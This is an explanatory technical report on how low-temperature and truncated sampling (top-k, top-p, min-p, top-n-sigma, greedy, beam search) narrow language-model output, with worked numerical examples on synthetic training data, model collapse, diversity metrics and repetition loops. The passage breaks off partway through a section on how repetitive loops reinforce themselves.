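# How low-temperature and truncated sampling narrow the text that language models produce for training

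## From next-token probabilities to a training set

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A decoding rule then picks one, and most rules in everyday use favour the likely ones. Some lower the "temperature" of the draw, which shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones. Others truncate it, which removes the unlikely options altogether. This usually helps a person who wants a single sensible answer, but another model trained on the resulting text cannot learn from what the rule kept out. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) defines synthetic data as any data sampled from a generative model, and this report uses the term for sampled text that is used for training.

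### Tokens, scores and the draw

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. To do this, it compresses the text so far into a list of thousands of numbers. Each token has its own list of the same length, and its logit is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

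The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Suppose the text so far is "The old bridge over the river was built of" and the vocabulary has four tokens, stone, wood, iron and rope, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

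Aboulalaâ separates decoding into two operations. The first reshapes the probabilities, and the second draws a token from the resulting distribution, for instance by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and writing "stone" if it falls below 0.64, "wood" if between 0.64 and 0.88, and so on. The sampling rules differ only in how they reshape the probabilities. Greedy decoding needs no draw, since it always takes the most probable token. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and continues until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

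If the reshaping step leaves the probabilities unchanged, the procedure is pure sampling. Only this rule samples exactly from the model's own distribution over whole texts, so it is the natural baseline for judging the others.

The usual alternatives have different origins. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, trace temperature, a term from statistical physics, back to *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985), which is about networks of simple units that switch on and off at random. Top-k sampling became popular through story generation. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) drew each word from the ten most likely candidates, because completely random sampling can introduce very unlikely words, and the model never saw such mistakes in training. Holtzman and colleagues then proposed top-p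 (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to cover a fixed share p of the probability.

### Why the tail matters

The tail is the set of outcomes that each have low probability. In the example above, it contains only "rope", but in a real model it contains tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

Rare words together make up a large share of human text. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, each word past rank 1,000 would appear less than once in 11,000 words, but together these words would make up about a third of all running text. Something similar presumably holds for facts, dialects and styles, though these can't be ranked as neatly. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that losing tail data can harm marginalised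 groups most, and that an average over all text may hide the harm.

Small probabilities also add up over the length of a text. As an illustration, Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens would then contain about 15 tail tokens on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. Aboulalaâ uses this arithmetic to argue for truncation, because the model conditions on what it has already written and a single implausible token can ruin the rest of the text. But by the same arithmetic, a rule that cuts off the tail always produces a kind of text that the model's full distribution would produce only about once in four million attempts.

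Cutting off the tail of the distribution is only partly a loss, since the tail contains both errors and legitimate rare language. Holtzman and colleagues call the tail unreliable because models give it too much probability in aggregate. A cut based on probability alone cannot separate the errors from the rare language, so it removes some of both.

### One example, from prompt to training set

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes one pipeline for turning next-token probabilities into training data. It starts with 4,200 prompts, each the first 8 to 16 words of a Wikipedia paragraph. The sentence about the bridge could be one of them.

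The model computes a distribution over next tokens from the prompt. Liu and Han decoded at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95, added two penalties on repeated tokens, and allowed at most 128 new tokens. In the four-token example, leaving the penalties aside, "stone", "wood" and "iron" together cover 0.97 of the probability. That exceeds 0.95, so top-p drops "rope" and rescales the others to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the program draws "stone", it writes the word and goes on to the next token.

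A quality filter then kept 2,100 of the 4,200 continuations. The stored data is plain text, so it contains the word "stone" but no record that the word had a probability of 0.64 or that "rope" was possible. Finally, Liu and Han fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the 2,100 texts. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. As in ordinary training, it adjusts the network to raise the probability of the tokens in the data.

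With enough similar prompts, the model that best fits the stored text is therefore one that matches the frequencies after truncation. Out of a thousand such bridges, about 32 would be rope with pure sampling, but none would be with top-p sampling at 0.95, however many prompts one adds.

This report focuses on the decoding rule, but a narrow choice of prompts will also make the dataset less varied, and a filter may well remove unusual text along with bad text. An experiment on decoding therefore has to hold the prompts and the filter fixed.

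### Recursive training and model collapse

Recursive training repeats the whole process with the newly trained model in place of the old one. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) set it out as a short algorithm in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tune a pretrained model on human text to produce the model at round 0. They then give it the openings of the human texts, collect its continuations, and fine-tune the original pretrained model on the new dataset to produce the model at round 1. That model generates the data for round 2, and so on. (Many papers call a round a "generation".) In every round, the openings are 256 tokens of human-written Wikipedia text, and only the continuations count towards the training loss.

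Experimental designs differ in ways that affect the outcome. Drayson and colleagues start each round from the same pretrained weights, so only text passes between rounds, whereas Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, keeps fine-tuning the current model, so changes to the weights carry over as well. Designs also differ in whether they keep the human data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes a fully synthetic loop, in which each model sees only its predecessor's output, from a partially synthetic one that keeps original data in the mix. The fully synthetic loop is useful for isolating a mechanism, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it poorly represents how leading laboratories pretrain their models, since nobody there deletes the old data after each round.

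Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety over rounds of recursive training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for two phases. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. They describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same figure and disagreed because the error had not grown without limit. It is therefore useful to check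 whether a result concerns quality or variety, and how it was measured.

Finite sampling is one of two causes of collapse that do not depend on the decoding rule. In a dataset of M independent draws, an outcome with probability 1/M appears once on average, but has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it is missing, a model that fits the data perfectly gives it probability zero, and it never appears again. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised setting, outcomes keep disappearing until a single one has all the probability.

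The other cause is imperfect fitting. The network may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve cannot fit data with two humps, or the learning procedure may introduce a bias. These errors can add unwanted variety by putting probability on text that the original model would never have produced.

Drayson and colleagues treat the decoding rule as a further contributor, one that earlier theory had proposed but nobody had properly tested on language models. In a thought experiment, unlimited samples and a perfect fit would isolate its effect. Pure sampling would then change nothing from one round to the next, while top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove "rope" in a single round. In real experiments all the causes act at once, so the closest substitute is a control run that uses pure sampling and keeps the prompts, sample size and training recipe the same.

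### Four measures

Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures how unpredictable a draw is, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely tokens have 2. The four bridge materials, with their unequal probabilities, have 1.37 bits. Keeping only stone and wood and rescaling their probabilities lowers the entropy to 0.84 bits. Srivastava applies the formula to two separate quantities, next-token probabilities and the word frequencies of a finished text. Greedy decoding has zero entropy at every step, but the resulting document still contains many different words, so its word-frequency entropy is above zero.

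Held-out perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text that it was not trained on. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, or equivalently one over the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a human sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, the same as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a later model has nearly lost the third token and gives it a probability of 1/2048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity rises to 16, even though the other three predictions are unchanged. A lower held-out perplexity is better. Holtzman and colleagues also report the perplexity of generated text, which should instead be close to the human value (12.38 in their data), and a very low value is a symptom of dull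 or repetitive writing.

N-gram diversity is the number of unique word sequences of length n divided by the total number of such sequences. "The cat sat and the cat slept" has six two-word sequences, five of them unique because "the cat" occurs twice, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. Papers differ in which lengths they use and how they combine them. Liu and Han use only four-word sequences. Drayson and colleagues combine lengths two to four in a product (their printed formula subtracts each fraction from one, but the scores they report rise with variety, as a plain product of the fractions would). *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds the fractions for lengths one to four, and also shows that text length strongly affects the score. Full news articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. Longer texts reuse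 more words, so comparisons need texts of equal length.

Self-BLEU measures overlap between different outputs. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, built it from BLEU, which scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with reference translations. They score each generated text against all the others as references and average the results, so a higher value means less variety. For example, the outputs "the bridge was stone" and "the bridge was wood" share three of four words and two of three word pairs. With sequences of up to two words, their self-BLEU is the geometric mean of 3/4 and 2/3, about 0.71. Yet each sentence taken alone has a perfect n-gram diversity of 1, because it repeats nothing within itself. A model that answered every prompt with the same fluent paragraph would therefore score well on diversity computed text by text, and only a comparison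 across outputs would reveal the repetition.

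## How greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p reshape the distribution

Every decoding rule starts from the model's next-token probabilities, so the rules are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry was late because of the" and the vocabulary has six tokens: fog with probability 0.50, wind with 0.20, tide with 0.12, ice with 0.08, strike with 0.06 and whale with 0.04. Pure sampling uses these probabilities unchanged, and the entropy of the distribution is 2.05 bits.

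### The rules on one distribution

Greedy decoding writes the token with the largest probability, argmax p_i, which in this case is always "fog".

Temperature divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, because exp(z_i / T) is exp(z_i) raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.7 the power is about 1.43, which turns fog's 0.50 into 0.371 and whale's 0.04 into 0.010. The six results add up to 0.575, and dividing by it gives fog 0.646 and whale 0.017. As T approaches zero, the rule turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

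Aboulalaâ describes a common way to program the draw. The program adds a separate random number G_i to each scaled logit z_i / T and picks the token with the largest sum. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability given by the formula. Multiplying all the sums by T does not change which is largest, so picking the largest z_i + T·G_i gives the same token. Temperature therefore sets the amount of noise added to the logits, and greedy decoding adds none.

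Top-k sampling sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the first k, and divides each survivor by the probability a that the survivors hold together:

q_i = p_i / a for the kept tokens, and q_i = 0 for the rest

With k = 3, fog, wind and tide survive and a is 0.82.

Top-p sampling also sorts the tokens, but it keeps them from the most probable down until their total probability reaches p, then rescales in the same way. With p = 0.85, the running totals are 0.50, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90, so it keeps four tokens. They hold 90% of the probability instead of 85%, because top-p cannot keep part of a token.

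| Rule | fog | wind | tide | ice | strike | whale | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 2.05 | 0.316 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.377 | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.070 | 2.34 | 0.231 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.646 | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.61 | 0.458 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.384 |
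| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.610 | 0.244 | 0.146 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.453 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but keeps every token possible. Fog starts out 12.5 times as likely as whale, and at T = 0.7 it is about 37 times as likely. Truncation removes some tokens entirely and preserves the ratios among the rest, so fog stays 2.5 times as likely as wind.

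In a finite dataset, the difference between temperature and top-k shrinks as the temperature falls. At T = 0.2, "whale" still has a positive probability but comes up only about once in 309,000 draws. A dataset of 100,000 draws would probably contain no whales, just as if top-k had removed the word. At T = 0.7, the same dataset would contain about 1,750 whales, compared with 4,000 under pure sampling, and a model trained on it could still learn that whales delay ferries.

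Truncation offers a guarantee that temperature lacks. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can ensure that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. However, any threshold also discards some tokens whose true probability is above zero. They trace some of the model's errors to the "softmax bottleneck", which arises because the network computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand numbers and so cannot produce every possible distribution. Because the form of this error is known, they can use it to prove that some tokens have nonzero true probability without using a threshold.

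### Why two draws coincide more often

The last column of the table gives the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution produce the same token:

C = Σ p_i²

If a pipeline building a dataset sends the ferry prompt to the model twice, C is the chance that the two continuations begin with the same word. The first words match about 32% of the time under pure sampling and about 46% of the time at T = 0.7. Srivastava presents three propositions about C as restatements of known facts, each with a short proof.

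Lowering the temperature always raises C, the sum of the squared probabilities, unless all the logits are equal. When the temperature drops very slightly, a token gains probability if its logit is above the average logit (weighted by probability) and loses probability if its logit is below. In the ferry example only fog is above the average, which is why even wind, the second most likely token, loses probability at T = 0.7. Since a higher logit means a higher probability, every token that gains was already more likely than every token that loses. Moving a small amount of probability d from a token with probability 0.04 to one with probability 0.50 adds about 2 × 0.50 × d to the sum of squares and subtracts about 2 × 0.04 × d. Each small drop in temperature therefore raises C, and so does a large drop, because it is a series of small ones.

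The second proposition is that top-k and top-p always raise C whenever they remove any probability. C is the average probability of a randomly drawn token, because a token's probability is the chance that a second draw will match it. Truncation raises this average in two steps. It first removes the draws with the lowest values, then divides every remaining value by a, which is less than 1. With k = 3, the first step raises the average from 0.316 to 0.371, and dividing by 0.82 raises it to 0.453. If all the tokens are equally likely, only the second step raises the average. In Srivastava's example, a context has 100 equally likely tokens, and keeping only 20 raises the collision probability from 1% to 5%.

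This proof only works if the rule keeps the most likely tokens, and not every rule does. If a rule kept only the two least likely tokens in the distribution 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, C would fall from 0.815 to 0.5. At least one published method can drop the most likely token. Typical sampling, which Aboulalaâ also describes, keeps tokens whose surprise, −log₂ p, is close to the entropy of the distribution. "Fog" has a surprise of 1 bit and "wind" 2.32 bits, while the entropy is 2.05 bits. With an allowance of half a bit either side, typical sampling would drop "fog" and always write "wind".

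The third proposition states that if a rule restricts the draw to a fixed set of k tokens, C cannot fall below 1/k, whatever the probabilities of those tokens. Top-k with k = 3 therefore leaves at least a one-in-three chance of a match at any temperature, whereas sampling from the full vocabulary at T = 1.5 gives a chance of 0.231.

Entropy usually falls as collision probability (C) rises, but the two measures can disagree about which of two rules is narrower. Top-k with k = 3 is clearly narrower than T = 0.7 by entropy (1.34 bits against 1.61), but very slightly less narrow by collision probability (0.453 against 0.458). Because C squares each probability, small probabilities add almost nothing to it. C therefore mostly reflects the probability of the most likely token, while entropy also reflects the loss of ice, strike and whale. This makes C inadequate on its own for measuring changes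 in the tail.

### Cuts of fixed and varying width

The number of sensible next tokens varies widely within a text. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is" with "The story begins with". After the first, nearly all the probability is on one token, but top-k with k = 40 still keeps 39 others, most of them wrong. Holtzman and colleagues point out that rescaling makes each of these slightly more likely than under pure sampling. After the second, hundreds of words would fit. If 400 tokens each had a probability of 0.25%, the same k would keep only a tenth of them and raise the chance that two samples pick the same token from 1 in 400 to 1 in 40. No single value of k suits both places, because a k small enough for the first makes the text bland at the second.

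The number of tokens top-p keeps depends on the context. At p = 0.95, it would keep 380 of the 400 equal tokens, but perhaps only "Paris" after the prompt about France. Holtzman and colleagues found that the number usually ranges from one to about a thousand. Top-p at 0.95 also never discards more than 5% of the probability, whereas the amount top-k discards varies widely. But if "Paris" has a probability of 0.96, top-p at 0.95 keeps nothing else and behaves like greedy decoding, so the model can no longer write "The capital of France is home to two million people".

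Top-p selects tokens by their cumulative probability, so its result depends on whether temperature is applied first. In the ferry example, top-p at 0.85 keeps four tokens from the original distribution. At T = 1.5, the first four add up to only 0.838, so top-p also keeps "strike". At T = 0.7, the first three add up to 0.904, so "ice" drops out. Applying T = 0.7 before top-p therefore both sharpens the distribution and removes an extra token, leaving 1.12 bits of entropy. Applying it after top-p, to the four tokens kept, leaves 1.35 bits. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

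With a full-sized vocabulary, a modest rise in temperature can undo top-p truncation in the contexts where top-p had kept the fewest tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.97 and 30,000 others share the remaining 0.03 equally. At T = 1, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the most likely token. At T = 1.3, that token's probability falls to 0.57 and the others' combined probability rises to 0.43, so top-p has to add about 26,500 of them to reach 0.95. Real tails are less even than this one.

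Two newer rules are designed to avoid this. Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. At a setting of 0.05, the threshold in the ferry example is 0.025, and min-p keeps all six tokens. In the heated context with 30,000 tail tokens, the threshold would be about 0.029, far above the probability of any tail token, so min-p would still keep only the top token. But the set of tokens it keeps does change with temperature, and at T = 0.7 min-p drops both "strike" and "whale".

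Top-n-sigma works on the logits and keeps the tokens within n standard deviations of the highest one:

keep token i if z_i > max_j z_j − n·σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary. As Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, shows, the kept set does not depend on temperature at all. Dividing the logits by T shrinks the gap between any token and the leader by the same factor as it shrinks σ, so a token inside the window stays inside. On the six ferry tokens, n = 1 keeps only fog and n = 2 keeps fog, wind and tide. (Six tokens are too few for the rule to make much sense. In a real vocabulary, the tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens largely determine σ.)

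### What a cut does over a whole text

As the example of the 3% tail showed, small cuts at each step compound over a text. If each of 200 steps keeps exactly 95% of the probability, the texts that can still be generated had only 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%, of the probability in the model's original distribution. A single token outside the kept set rules out a text, so the lost texts include many that are ordinary except for one unusual name or verb.

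In practice top-p keeps more than this, because it overshoots its target at most steps. If each step kept 97%, the surviving share would be 0.23%, and at 99% it would be 13%. Both are still large losses. A model that is nearly certain at most steps loses much less of its range at the same p than one that is often unsure.

The effect of low temperature also compounds across a text, though it never reduces any text's probability to zero. At T = 0.7, "whale" has 0.44 times its original probability. A text that depends on ten choices as unusual as this one would be about 4,000 times less likely than under pure sampling.

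Truncation also distorts the relative probabilities of the texts that survive. Suppose two texts have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. If top-k keeps all the probability at every step of the first text, that text stays at 0.30. If the second passes through one flat context where top-k keeps only 51%, rescaling raises it to 0.25 / 0.51, or 0.49, making it the more likely of the two. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compare this step-by-step rescaling with a version that removes the same texts but rescales all the survivors by one common factor, which would preserve their ranking. They prove that the gap between the two versions can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The gap, measured as an average log-ratio of probabilities, is at most the number of steps times log(1/a), where a is the smallest share of probability kept at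 any step. For 200 steps with a = 95%, the limit is 14.8 bits. Top-k gives a much weaker guarantee, since in a completely flat context with a vocabulary of 50,000, k = 100 keeps only 0.2% of the probability.

Gareev and colleagues compared the faithful version with the usual step-by-step version on four models from the open research family Pythia, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They tried eight values of k from 5 to 10,000 and eight values of p from 0.01 to 0.99, and generated up to 512 tokens at a time. Exact global rescaling would need a sum over all possible texts, so they approximated it by drawing 500 texts in turn and accepting or rejecting each according to its probability. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. In most settings the faithful version did worse, and the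 step-by-step version produced longer and less repetitive text. The example with two texts shows a likely reason. Step-by-step rescaling favours texts that pass through flat contexts, where many continuations are possible, over the most predictable texts, so it seems to restore some of the variety that truncation removes.

### Cooling tokens and cooling texts

Temperature also affects single tokens and whole texts differently. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling, but it does not do the same to the probabilities of whole texts, even though a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the opposite belief a common misconception.

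The reason is once again the rescaling. Write Z_t for the total by which the rule divides at step t. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the probability of a text x under token-by-token temperature as

r(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

Applying temperature T to whole texts would divide every p(x)^(1/T) by the same number. Applying it token by token instead divides p(x)^(1/T) by the product of the normalizing constants Z_t from each step. Each Z_t depends on the words written so far, so this product generally varies between texts, and the two methods give different distributions.

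Token-level temperature can make the most likely text less likely, as an example adapted from Karan and Du shows. After "She flew to", suppose the model writes "Hong Kong" with probability 0.444, "New York" with 0.278 and "New Delhi" with 0.278. The first token is then "Hong" with probability 0.444 and "New" with 0.556. Token-level sampling at T = 0.5 squares these two numbers and rescales them, so "Hong" falls to 0.39. Tempering the whole texts instead squares 0.444, 0.278 and 0.278 and rescales them, so "Hong Kong" rises to 0.56. Token-level temperature favors "New" because it is the more likely first word, even though its probability is split between two destinations that are each less likely than Hong Kong.

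Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the exact correction in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Tempering whole texts while generating one token at a time requires multiplying each token's tempered weight by an extra factor, the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 this factor is a sum of squares, the collision probability of the continuations. It is 1 after "Hong" and 0.5 after "New", and using these values gives the correct probability of 0.56 for "Hong". At the last token nothing follows, so the factor disappears and per-token temperature matches whole-text temperature. Earlier in the text, the number of continuations to sum over grows exponentially with the remaining length, which is why ordinary software applies temperature to single tokens. Methods that temper whole texts have to approximate. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite parts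 of a finished draft, and *Power-SMC* (2026) attaches a correcting weight to each token during generation.

The gap between token-level and whole-text temperature can be arbitrarily wide. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs two-token texts on which the two almost never agree. In one example, the first token is A with probability 1/11 or B with probability 10/11. A is always followed by the same word, while B is followed by any of 10,000 equally likely words. At T = 0.5, token-level sampling produces A about 1% of the time, while tempering whole texts produces A about 99% of the time.

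Srivastava's first proposition, that cooling raises the chance that two draws of a token match, does not carry over to whole texts. In the flight example, two texts from pure sampling match with probability 0.352. At T = 0.5 with the usual token-level rule, this falls to 0.338, because cooling has pushed probability towards "New", where the text branches. Tempering the whole texts would have raised it to 0.411. Cooling should still reduce variety in most real text, and Srivastava's experiments, which measure whole corpora, mostly support this, but the token-level proof does not guarantee it, so it has to be measured.

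Greedy decoding also considers only the next token at each step. It starts with "New" and ends with a destination whose probability is 0.278, although "Hong Kong" has a probability of 0.444. Beam search is an older method designed to fix this. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. With a width of two, it would keep both "Hong" and "New" after the first step and find "Hong Kong" at the second. This works well for translation and other tasks where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often dull or repetitive, and it is also very unlike an ordinary sample. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.50 at every step, pure sampling would produce the greedy text of 20 tokens about once in a million attempts.

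### Truncation and accuracy at everyday temperatures

Truncation narrows what a model can write, and people usually defend it as a way to keep out errors. How much it helps depends on how often the tail causes errors at the temperatures people use. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, collected default temperatures as of July 2026. The default is 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 0.8 in llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own machines, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Mistral suggests an unusually low 0.15 for its instruction-following models. Earlier studies had reported gains from the truncation methods min-p and top-n-sigma at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, well above all of these settings.

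La Rosa tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They answered at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, three times per question. Ten of the models also ran with greedy decoding and with four truncation rules, each at the setting its inventors or first users chose: top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-n-sigma at 1.

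Without truncation, six of the 13 models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they more often ran on to the length limit or ended without choosing an option, not because they gave more wrong answers. In a sample that La Rosa had another model inspect, all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's overlong texts at 1.3 had broken down into nonsense, while all eight at 0.7 were sensible reasoning cut off by the length limit. The breakdown comes from small tail probabilities compounding over a long text, which fits with the longer task suffering more.

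Truncation helped where this breakdown had begun and made little difference elsewhere. On the six robust models tested with all the rules, La Rosa made 96 comparisons with plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. On the fragile models at 1.3, every rule improved accuracy, and the best rule for each model and task brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that had lost much accuracy by 1.0, and at that temperature min-p and top-n-sigma each raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy by about 11 points. In one exception, applying top-p before temperature raised accuracy by 12 points on Hermes-3, a fragile model, at 0.7, but this may be chance, since there were 72 such comparisons on the fragile models and only 50 questions per task.

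The MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.3 also match what the arithmetic of temperature and truncation predicts. Plain sampling scored 7%. Applying top-p after temperature raised this only to 16%, because the high temperature had shifted probability into the tail and so enlarged the set of tokens that top-p kept. Applying top-p first, which removed the tail before temperature could raise its probability, gave 37.5%. Min-p reached 39.5%. Top-n-sigma, which keeps the same tokens at any temperature, reached 48.8%, about the same as plain sampling at temperature 0.7.

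For tasks like these, a pipeline that samples a robust model at a temperature of 1 or below loses part of the distribution for little or no gain in accuracy. The test was too small to rule out a gain of up to 9 points on the robust models, and the MMLU-Pro questions in the main comparison were all about business. La Rosa also measured only accuracy on questions with one checkable answer. The study did not measure the variety of the output or test open-ended writing, which Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p for.

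## Why likelihood-seeking decoding repeats itself

Greedy decoding and low temperatures reduce variety within a single text as well as between texts. A model that always writes its most probable token often ends up repeating one phrase until it reaches the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this failure in the paper that introduced top-p sampling.

### Eight ways to decode GPT-2

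Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They gave it openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table gives their results for human text and eight of the rules.

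| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity | Zipf coefficient | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
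| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply word frequency falls with rank. It is the exponent s when frequency is proportional to 1/rank^s, and a higher value means that the most common words take up more of the text. The coefficient does not distinguish decoding rules well, since beam search comes closer to the human value than top-p does, even though more than a quarter of beam search's passages end in a loop.

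Perplexity separates them much better. The greedy text has a perplexity of 1.50, so its tokens had an average probability of 0.67 (taking the geometric mean), while the tokens of the human text had an average of 0.08. Greedy decoding and beam search therefore fail by staying far too close to the model's first choices. Given a news item about stranded whales, beam search wrote that their number had risen by more than 50 per cent, and then wrote it again and again. (Wider beams loop less by this measure, but largely because their texts are shorter. With a width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt.)

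Pure sampling has the opposite problem. Its text has an average token probability of 0.04, about half the human figure, and the passage about whales drifted into a migration of "umidauda", a nonexistent animal. If the model's distribution matched human writing, pure sampling would produce text with the same perplexity as human text. The gap is evidence that GPT-2 gave unlikely tokens too much total probability.

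Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p partly because of its HUSE score, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when generated text is harder to tell from human text. Truncated sampling methods at first scored close to zero because they give most tokens no probability, so the researchers mixed the original distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. After this change, top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97 and top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for pure sampling. Because the top-p score was measured with part of the tail restored, it is poor evidence that truncation preserves the variety of human text.

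### Why human text is not the most probable text

GPT-2 gave the human passages much lower probability per token than it gave the output of beam search, so a better search for high-probability text would move even further away from them. This is evidence against the explanation that beam search repeats itself because it doesn't examine every possible text and misses good ones with even higher probability. Human writing rarely stays at high probability for several tokens in a row, because it regularly uses less likely and more informative words.

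Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is an intrinsic property of language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, training larger models in the same way would not solve the problem.

That theory of conversation may be right, but it isn't needed to explain why the most probable text can be repetitive. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, while an ordinary sequence has about 60. So even a perfect model of the coin would produce nothing but heads if decoded for its most probable sequence.

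### How a loop feeds itself

A language model's probabilities depend on what it has already written. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even for random ones.

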